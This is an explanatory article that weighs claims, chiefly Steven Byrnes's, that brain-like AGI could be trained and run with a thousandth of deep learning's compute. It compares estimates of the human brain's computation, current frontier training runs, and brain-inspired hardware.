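# Claims that a future AI paradigm will need far less compute than deep learning

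## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, learns from examples. Nearly all of today's best-known AI systems rely on it, including large language models (LLMs), which developers train mainly to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act. One of the main reasons these systems have improved is that developers keep devoting more computation, or "compute", to them.

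Some researchers think deep learning uses far more compute than intelligence requires. They expect a new paradigm, meaning a family of methods that share a way of learning or reasoning, to match or surpass today's systems with a hundredth, a thousandth or even less of the computation. Steven Byrnes makes the boldest detailed forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), guessing that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. Nobody has built such a system. Proponents argue from the human brain, from how people learn, and from results on a much smaller scale.

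### How researchers count computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, so dividing a number of FLOP by a speed in FLOP/s gives a time in seconds. The amounts in AI are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

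Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run it once, for instance to answer a question. As a rule of thumb, a standard LLM with N parameters (adjustable numbers) that learns from D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × N × D FLOP to train and about 2 × N FLOP per token to run. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but only 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it later reads or writes. Running it would take as much compute as training it after about 30 trillion tokens, a total that a popular product can reach.

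Developers decide how much to spend with the help of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, roughly how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss after pretraining, the first and text-predicting stage, can forecast how strong a model will be at that point. It leaves out what the model gains from the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. In its simplest form a scaling law is

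L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that depend on the method. The best-known early paper on the subject, from 2020, put α at about 0.05 for LLMs. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, which is a large part of why progress by scale alone is so expensive.

The formula also distinguishes two ways a new method could need less compute. If the method had the same α but a C₀ a thousand times smaller, it would reach every level of loss with a thousandth of the compute. If α changed instead, the saving would depend on the size of the training run. Both changes may occur in practice. Byrnes points out that the 2020 paper plotted separate curves for two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that LLMs now use, and that the curves do not coincide. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent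 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique that cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP might cut it by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A claim that a method needs a thousand times less compute is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of performance.

### What the largest models use now

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was probably trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

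Most such figures are estimates, because companies usually keep the real ones secret. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. This is reasonable if companies get similar results from similar amounts of compute, but it overestimates the compute used by a company that is much more efficient than its competitors.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to be such a company. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms but added that compute remains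 essential. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that, because the statement covers only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more.

So a fair benchmark for a frontier model at the end of 2026 is around 10²⁶ FLOP, and several times that for the largest. But one training run is a small part of what a company spends. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost roughly $200,000. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $67 million, and Anthropic's quarterly bill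 would pay for about 150 of them. Much of the money goes to serving customers, and much of the rest to experiments and models that are never released.

### What "less compute" can mean

People who predict cheaper AI often have different savings in mind, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

A method can take little compute to train and a lot to run, or the reverse. A program that searches through thousands of possible answers may need almost no training but a great deal of inference. A small model that learns by imitating a large one takes little compute to run, but somebody had to train the large one first. The research behind a method can also use far more compute than the final training run. If a team needs a thousand failed experiments to find a recipe, the compute used in the successful run is a good guide to what the next team will need to copy it, but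 not to what the research took.

A chip that does the same arithmetic with a tenth of the electricity saves energy but performs the same number of FLOP. Claims for "brain-inspired" hardware are often about energy rather than FLOP, and so is the familiar remark that the brain runs on about 20 watts. A FLOP count also excludes the movement of data between a computer's memory and its processor. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that a graphics card falls furthest short of a brain in moving data rather than in arithmetic.

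A prediction that human-level AI will *eventually* fit on a desktop computer is much weaker than a prediction that the first human-level AI will. The first system to reach some level of ability is usually wasteful, because its makers are trying to find out whether it works at all, and engineers make it more efficient later. Someone could therefore accept the weaker prediction and still expect the first human-level AI to need an enormous data centre.

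The range of tasks matters most. Chess programs that run on a phone can beat the world champion, but that doesn't show that a phone has enough computing power for general intelligence. When a small system beats an LLM on one type of puzzle, the result may reflect something important about learning or just something about the puzzle.

Finally, a more sample-efficient learner needs less data or experience to reach a given level of performance, but not necessarily less compute. By the rule of thumb above, cutting D a thousandfold cuts training compute a thousandfold if nothing else changes. But if the learner also goes over each example a thousand times, or works on it for a thousand times as long, it uses as much compute as before.

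### The strongest version: one gaming card

Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes a claim that is strong on nearly every one of these counts. He expects that LLMs will never become AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. As a test, he points out that a person can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, which he does not believe an LLM will ever do without human help. He instead expects "brain-like AGI", his term for future AI that uses the learning principles of the human brain. Byrnes thinks that these principles are fairly simple, that nobody has yet worked them out, and that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is proof that they exist.

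He makes two claims about compute. The first is that AGI working at human level and human speed will need something like "one consumer gaming GPU" (a graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs). This covers both running the system and training it from scratch, with no knowledge copied from an earlier model. The second is that such an AI could do things LLMs cannot, using 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He calls the first claim a guess, based largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and refers readers to an earlier essay for the reasoning. Separately, he expects the change from unimpressive to superhuman to be very sudden.

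The two statements do not quite agree when converted to the same units. Byrnes's benchmark for 2022 is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the top gaming card of that period, has a peak speed of about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the training would take 2.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than seven and a half years without interruption. Byrnes supposes in a footnote that training on a single card might take "many months".

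Part of the gap closes if the card works at lower precision. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so developers normally train them with 16-bit numbers and sometimes with 8-bit ones, which a chip can process much faster than more precise numbers. The rest closes if the researchers have better equipment, and Byrnes expects them to use at least "ten H100s or whatever". The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that anyone can rent.

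| Hardware | Precision | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 2 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 7.6 years |
| One RTX 4090 | 16-bit | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 years |
| One RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11.5 months |
| Ten H100s | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 23 days |
| Ten H100s | 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 12 days |

These times assume that the chips never wait for data. Real training runs often reach less than half the peak speed, which would more than double every entry in the last column.

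The thousandfold figure therefore fits the ten H100s fairly well, especially as Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. The claim about a single gaming card is stronger. Nine months on one RTX 4090 at 32-bit precision comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 10,000 times less than GPT-4 used. At 8-bit precision and full speed, the total is about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which nearly matches the thousandfold figure. A gap of up to tenfold is not a serious flaw in a rough guess. But the figure to test is 2 × 10²² FLOP, because he ties it to a known model. It is 5,000 times less than 10²⁶ FLOP and 25,000 times less than Grok 4's total. At the 2025 price given above, that much compute would cost about $13,000.

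### Who else expects a cheaper method

Byrnes places himself in a small minority. He estimates that more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a continuous path to superhuman AI. Many well-known researchers outside those fields also doubt that LLMs are enough, but few make a similar claim about compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did much to start the field of AI safety, holds the view closest to Byrnes's. Byrnes credits him in particular with the older scenario in which a small team builds a superhuman AI with very little hardware, a "brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky has also suggested that a well enough designed AGI could run on a home computer from 1995, which managed perhaps 10⁸ operations per second, around a millionth of the speed of the RTX 4090. That is far less hardware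 than Byrnes proposes, but Yudkowsky's claim concerns the minimum needed to run a mature design and doesn't give a figure for training one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns from watching and touching things, and that LLMs cannot plan properly. These claims are about what AI systems can do and what data they should learn from. His research groups have reported compute savings for particular models, but he is not known for predicting that human-level AI will take little compute to train, and learning from video could easily take a lot.

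The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable at reasoning and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. He favours neurosymbolic hybrids, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logical search. Marcus thinks the industry has spent far too much money on scale. His criticism is about how much the extra compute improves the systems, and it doesn't imply that hybrids would need a thousandth as much.

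Among company founders, Jeff Hawkins of Numenta has the view closest to Byrnes's, and he first got Byrnes interested in the brain. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes told the podcaster Liron Shapira that Hawkins thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, that it differs from deep learning, and that he is well on the way to understanding it. Byrnes accepts the first two points and doubts the third. None of the three includes a FLOP figure. Numenta has separately advertised large speed gains from sparse networks, in which most connections are absent, but those gains are for running a network on particular chips.

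François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to build AI that learns as efficiently as people do, by combining deep learning with a search for short programs that explain the examples. They promise AI that needs fewer examples. Whether it would also need less compute depends on how much searching each new problem requires.

### The opposing view

The contrary position is that capable AI will keep needing large amounts of compute whatever the method. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* offers a historical argument for this, contending that compute was the binding constraint on AI through the decades when progress was slow. It asks what Shannon would have had to spend in 1946 to train a model using about 10²⁶ FLOP. It attributes the constraint to inefficient hardware rather than reluctance to buy more of it. Even the data depended on cheap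 computers, because the internet could not fill up with text until ordinary people owned machines to write it on.

This is good evidence about deep learning but weaker evidence about undiscovered methods, because the sum in the thought experiment is the price of training an LLM. Byrnes would reply that Shannon was missing an algorithm.

Several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match its performance without going much beyond it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* infers that these designs share a bottleneck and that most improvement comes from scale. The argument is weaker because the designs are so similar. They all learn to predict text by the same basic procedure of small numerical corrections, whereas Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be a very different learning algorithm.

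A more moderate form of the opposing view is harder to answer, because it allows that a method needing far less compute may exist. It holds that people will first find an inefficient version of the method and run it on the largest computers available, because those computers will be there and the rewards for being first are high. Anthropic's recent figures are at least consistent with this. Better algorithms let the company train frontier models with less compute than outsiders had supposed, yet by You's calculation its total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

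The commenter who supplied the price of compute argues that a system able to automate large parts of AI research would appear on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card. Byrnes disagrees about the interval because he thinks researchers will have done most of the work of making the method efficient while it still looks like a curiosity and nobody sees a reason to give it a data centre.

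## Does the human brain show that general intelligence needs little compute?

Byrnes bases his forecast mainly on the human brain, which is also the usual evidence for milder versions of the claim. The brain is a physical object that produces general intelligence, so the amount of computation it performs must be enough to do so. If that amount is small by the standards of a modern data centre, a method that needs little compute exists, even though nobody yet knows how to program it.

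To infer from the brain that an AI could need little compute, one has to estimate how many FLOP/s it would take to do the brain's work, multiply by the time a person spends learning, and show that ordinary chips can supply that much compute. One also needs a reason to expect that researchers will find a method as good as the brain's.

### Counting the brain's operations

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* describes the most thorough attempt at an estimate, which Joe Carlsmith made in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he then worked. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods. He puts most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's working parts.

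Brain cells called neurons communicate through brief electrical impulses, or spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to others through junctions called synapses, and it makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. The heart of the method is a multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses and that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total. One FLOP is enough for a simple model of what each arrival does, such as adding a number to a running total in the receiving neuron. He allows up to 100 FLOP in case the biology is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

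The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives the same range. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. The brain has other signals, including chemical ones, but they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, and he doubts they would add much compute.

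This leaves a ten-thousandfold range, and the true figure could fall outside it. One research group needed such a large neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail that imitating a whole brain the same way might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model may not need to represent every one. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10 percent.

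Carlsmith's "functional" method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are higher, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies these numbers by between a thousand and a million, giving a range of 10¹² to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence that the mechanistic estimate is too low, but the range is too wide to correct it.

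All these figures are estimates of how much compute would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in a bridge. The same number of bricks would be enough for another bridge like it, but a better design might use fewer.

### How Byrnes gets down to 10¹⁴

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, uses low values in Carlsmith's formula. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because he thinks the higher number wrongly treats all neurons like the large, well-connected ones in the cortex. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is more accurate than 1. To be safe, he allows for 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second, and he counts one FLOP for each. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³.

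Byrnes then argues that the real requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers would not need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He expects future researchers to understand the brain's learning method and write it in a form that suits computer chips. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only because biology is slow. For example, he believes that the cerebellum, which contains about half of the brain's neurons, largely compensates for slow nerve signals.

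A later addition to the essay gives an example from video games. One programmer's near-perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with a 3-megahertz processor, struggled to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The PCs' clock speeds differ by a factor of about 120, in line with Byrnes's guess. But even the less exact emulators needed a faster clock than the original console, so the example supports the idea that an AI could need less compute than a faithful simulation of the brain, but not necessarily less than the brain itself.

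Byrnes says he has not justified the factor of 100, but his main estimate doesn't depend on it. He keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a "very conservative" upper bound, with the extra factor as a margin for error. If each spike needed 100 FLOP at each synapse and the factor of 100 were also right, the answer would still be 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

In 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one RTX 4090 would be enough to *run* an AGI at human speed. The AGI would have to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But the estimate assumes a fairly mature design, because it is for three years after the knowledge of how to build such a system becomes widespread, which leaves time for engineers to make it efficient.

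### How much does a brain store?

A card also needs enough memory to store the AGI's knowledge. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes (GB). The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so storing even one byte per synapse would take at least 100,000 GB.

Byrnes argues that the brain has learned far less than its synapses could hold. He guesses that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, would compress to about 100 GB with little loss. He also guesses that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does, so a person would hold about 1 GB of such knowledge. He estimates that this knowledge occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

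That is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes's best explanation is that hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex each handle a different part of the scene, and each presumably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge, whereas a computer can learn this once and apply it everywhere. But this explanation applies only to the primary visual cortex, which is a modest part of the whole, and Byrnes has no equally clear explanation for the rest. He suggests that a synapse takes part in calculations as well as storing information, so a fact useful in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

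Measurements of synapses point to a much larger capacity. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* reports that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. With 26 possible sizes, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses could hold nearly 60,000 GB. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because the brain may use only a small part of that capacity, but it means his figure depends on how much people actually know, which nobody has measured.

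In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, perhaps 3 GB of text even when well compressed. Byrnes thinks the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but 100 GB would not fit in the card's memory. An ordinary PC could hold the rest in its main memory, though the card would reach it tens of times more slowly. His argument would then depend on a further suggestion that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any moment. People often need a hint before they recall something, which they wouldn't if the brain checked every memory for each thought.

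He also conceded that a learner may need much more memory while learning than afterwards, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations, most of which will prove wrong. Something similar happens in deep learning, where training a large network and then compressing it often works better than training a small one. So 10 GB may be too little to train an AGI even if it is enough to run one.

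### A lifetime of learning

At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 10²³ FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). That is 1/200 of GPT-4's training compute and 1/1,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP typical of frontier models now. Byrnes's training claim of 2 × 10²² FLOP is a fifth of the brain's total, so it relies on some of his margin for error.

The comparison changes completely with the estimate of the brain's speed.

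| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Source of the figure | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10²² | 2,000 times less | 10,000 times less |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 10²³ | 200 times less | 1,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 10²⁴ | 20 times less | 100 times less |
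| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10²⁶ | 5 times more | The same |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith's outer limit | 10³⁰ | 50,000 times more | 10,000 times more |

So a thousandfold saving requires a figure close to Byrnes's low reading of the neuroscience. Carlsmith's middle figure implies a saving over current models of about a hundredfold. At the top of his main range there is no saving, and the largest training runs have already used more compute than a human lifetime.

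GPT-3 is perhaps a more revealing comparison. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is only as much computation as a brain would do in three lifetimes at Byrnes's rate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. GPT-3 clearly lacks human-level intelligence. If Byrnes's rate is roughly right, people get much more general ability than GPT-3 from a similar amount of computation, and the difference must come from how they learn, what they learn from or what they are born with. However, Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much general knowledge as a person.

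Brains and LLMs also divide their compute very differently between learning and working. Byrnes notes that a brain does about 20 times as much computation in growing from a baby into a competent 20-year-old engineer as it does in one year of engineering work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the equivalent ratio for AI, between training a model and running it for a year, at several hundred million. One explanation is that a brain is a very large network that stops training early. By the scaling laws for LLMs, a network with as many connections as the brain should train for millions of years. Byrnes finds this only partly convincing, because he thinks the brain's usable memory is far smaller than its number of synapses implies, and he sees no strong reason for LLM scaling laws to apply to the cortex.

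### Can a graphics card do the same work?

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the physical limits of brains and computers, accepts that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. But in comments on Byrnes's essay, he denies that a GPU rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could do the same work.

Graphics cards reach their rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large grids of numbers without skipping the zeros. The brain's wiring is sparse: each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. To simulate it with a card running at full speed, a programmer would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and multiply by those too. Cannell estimates that this would increase the number of connections at least tenfold, to 10¹⁵. Updating all of them 100 times a second would require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

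Most of that thousandfold increase arises because the dense version recalculates everything at every step, whereas a real neuron is silent most of the time and uses very little computation while silent. A program that skipped silent neurons would avoid much of this computation, but current GPUs are poor at skipping in irregular patterns.

Cannell's other objection is that one graphics card can't read data fast enough to run a single mind. An RTX 4090 can perform about 100 times as many operations each second as the 10¹² or so bytes it can read from its memory. This works well when the card uses each number it reads many times, as it does when an LLM serves many customers at once. But a single mind thinking one thought at a time would use each connection once and then need the next. Cannell calculates that it would take about 100 cards to supply the data fast enough.

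In an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated an even larger shortage of memory. He wrote that a single graphics chip from 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Spreading the network over about 1,000 chips would solve this, and together the chips could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, because each number fetched from memory could be used for all the copies. An engineer who commented on Byrnes's essay reached a similar conclusion. He estimated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could in theory match the brain's operations, but that the connections would fill 68,000 GB, far more than even several dozen such chips can hold.

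Byrnes answers that an AGI need not have 10¹⁴ connections, because it needs to hold only 10 to 100 GB of knowledge. Cannell replies that compact storage requires more computation. For example, a three-dimensional scene can be stored as a small neural network, which takes up little space but must use all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes up much more space but gives the colour in a few steps. If the brain is more like the lookup table, then fitting its knowledge into a gaming card's memory would increase the FLOP required.

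Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, which he regards as the compact kind of storage. If Cannell were right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. Byrnes supposes that the language areas make up a tenth of the cortex and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, so a thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that the equivalent step in GPT-3, including the calculations for learning from it, takes 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as much. The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹², which reduces GPT-3's advantage to about threefold. By Cannell's own numbers, the two are roughly equal. The brain is not far ahead on any of these estimates, which favours Byrnes, although equating one word from GPT-3 with one human thought is a very loose comparison. Byrnes still lowered his probabilities slightly after hearing Cannell's criticisms.

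The dispute matters much more for the claim about a single gaming card than for the claim that AGI needs little compute. Cannell himself thought that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics chips in a month or less, for about $1 million. If each chip ran at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a typical peak for a data-centre chip of that time, a full month of training would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for a current frontier run. This would be too expensive for a hobbyist, but many small companies could afford it.

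### What evolution contributed

Evolution shaped the newborn brain's structure, instincts and way of learning over hundreds of millions of years. A count of the brain's compute that begins at birth leaves out that process. On this view, a human lifetime resembles the last stage of training, when developers adapt a model that has already learned a great deal.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his estimates to forecast when AI would become transformative, calculated both extremes in 2020. Her "lifetime anchor" assumes that training an AI takes about as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of a frontier training run, before any allowance for artificial systems being less efficient. Her "evolution anchor" adds up the activity of all the nervous systems in our ancestors' populations since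 neurons first appeared. It comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a thousand trillion times more than a frontier run. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent, and relied mostly on estimates in between.

The usual reply is that the genome is too small to contain much learned knowledge. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. Much of it has no known function, and much of the rest builds other parts of the body. Even if every letter described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 16,000 synapses. GPT-3's parameters, stored at full precision, take up nearly a thousand times as much space as the genome. Evolution therefore cannot have passed down anything like a trained network. Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a learning program, and the adult brain to the trained model it produces.

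This is a good argument about what the genome contains, but it doesn't settle how hard those contents are to find. The combination to a 20-digit lock fits on a scrap of paper, but finding it by trying every possibility could take 10²⁰ attempts. The brain's learning method could likewise be short and still be very hard to discover.

Researchers can narrow the search for a working design by reasoning about why earlier designs failed, testing ideas on small models, and studying brains, which are working examples. Evolution also selected animals for survival and reproduction, so most of its 10⁴¹ FLOP went toward things other than intelligence. Byrnes accepts that some features of the brain are finely adjusted, such as how its regions connect and how fast they learn, but he expects that a small team could find workable settings by trial and error.

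Trial and error also uses compute. If the team needed a thousand full-length trials at 10²³ FLOP each, the search would use 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as training a frontier model today. Most trials could probably be much shorter, because the team could often spot bad settings early. But some human abilities take years to appear, and a team that stopped every trial at the equivalent of age two might not know which designs would later have learned physics. The genome argument makes it very unlikely that the search would need as much compute as evolution, but the first successful project could still use many times the compute of one lifetime.

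### What the first working method would need

Even if we knew that the brain does exactly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it wouldn't follow that the first AGI will need a similar amount. Yudkowsky argued this in 2021 in a reply to Cotra's forecast. He said that an AI built on different principles from the brain will use resources differently, so one can infer little from the brain's consumption about when AI will arrive or how much compute it will take. He parodied the inference by arguing that, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, AGI must appear once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

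Yudkowsky's argument implies that a first method could be much less efficient than the brain, or more efficient at the things that matter. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that playing chess better than any human takes much less computation than an insect's brain performs. Christiano thinks it conceivable that a mind no more powerful than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would outdo people at both. There was no selection pressure for such a mind, so the brain is no evidence of how well it would work.

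Byrnes worries more that AGI will need more compute than he estimates. He thinks the most likely way his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more is that researchers miss a principle the brain uses to save computation, build AGI without it, and make up the difference with larger machines. Many LLM developers think something fairly close to this is already happening. If they are right, the brain still shows that a method needing less compute exists, but researchers would discover it after AGI, perhaps with AGI's help.

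Byrnes's answer depends on his belief that the brain's principles are simple. This is a judgement about neuroscience that the FLOP estimates cannot support. Someone could accept the estimate that the brain performs 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, agree that the genome is small, and still expect those principles to take 50 years to find.

### Watts are not FLOP

Converting the 20 watts in Yudkowsky's parody into operations per second requires knowing the energy used per operation, which differs enormously between machines.

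Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt device such as the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith's "limit method" is based on this, but the resulting ceiling is tens of millions of times higher than Byrnes's estimate. The brain also uses much of its energy for purposes other than computation. Byrnes points out that when a spike travels along a nerve fibre, the fibre consumes energy all the way while only moving a signal from one place to another.

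Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* explains how the brain can use little energy while performing many operations. In a graphics chip, most of the energy goes into moving data along wires. Reading all the connections of a brain-sized network once, from memory chips 3 centimetres away, would take about 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores a connection and performs the calculation in the same place, so the brain only has to transmit the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer. The brain also works about a million times more slowly than a chip, which further reduces the power it needs. An artificial device built this way could run on a few watts and still perform all 10¹⁴ operations a second.

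Energy is not a serious obstacle to AGI. Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is less than the minimum wage in most rich countries.

### Brain-inspired hardware in 2026

Companies and laboratories have recently announced several devices with savings of a thousandfold or more. Most of these savings are in energy, and some are still goals.

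Unconventional AI, a startup led by Naveen Rao, former head of AI at the software company Databricks, wants to run modern AI on about a thousandth of the energy today's machines use. *Introducing Un-0* (2026) presents the company's first model, which generates images with a network of oscillators, devices that swing back and forth like metronomes. Linked oscillators pull one another into rhythm. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, the model starts with a large group of oscillators in random positions and adds a smaller group whose positions represent a category, such as shoes. The smaller group pulls the rest towards a pattern, and a separate decoder turns the pattern into a picture.

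The Next Web reports that Un-0 runs on a software simulation of oscillator hardware that the company hasn't built yet, so it currently uses ordinary chips and ordinary FLOP. The published models make pictures of only 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, according to Unconventional AI's *Un-0* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At the larger size, the best version scored 6.74 on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. That matches the scores of well-known image generators when they first appeared, but Live Science quotes the company as saying that conventional methods remain ahead on quality and make better use of their parameters. Un-0 shows that a simulated network of oscillators can learn to draw small pictures, but it provides no measurement of the energy saving and no evidence that the method needs fewer operations.

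Another group has measured a real oscillator device, though for a much smaller task. In June 2026 the American Institute of Physics reported on a design in which coupled oscillators replace one layer of an image-recognition network. One of the researchers, Seyedeh Atiyeh Abbasi Jalal, put its energy use per operation at about a millionth of a leading graphics chip's. The group modeled the device's behavior in the network from measurements of it. The saving applies only to the replaced layer, so if that layer accounted for 90 percent of a network's energy, replacing it could reduce the total by at most a factor of ten.

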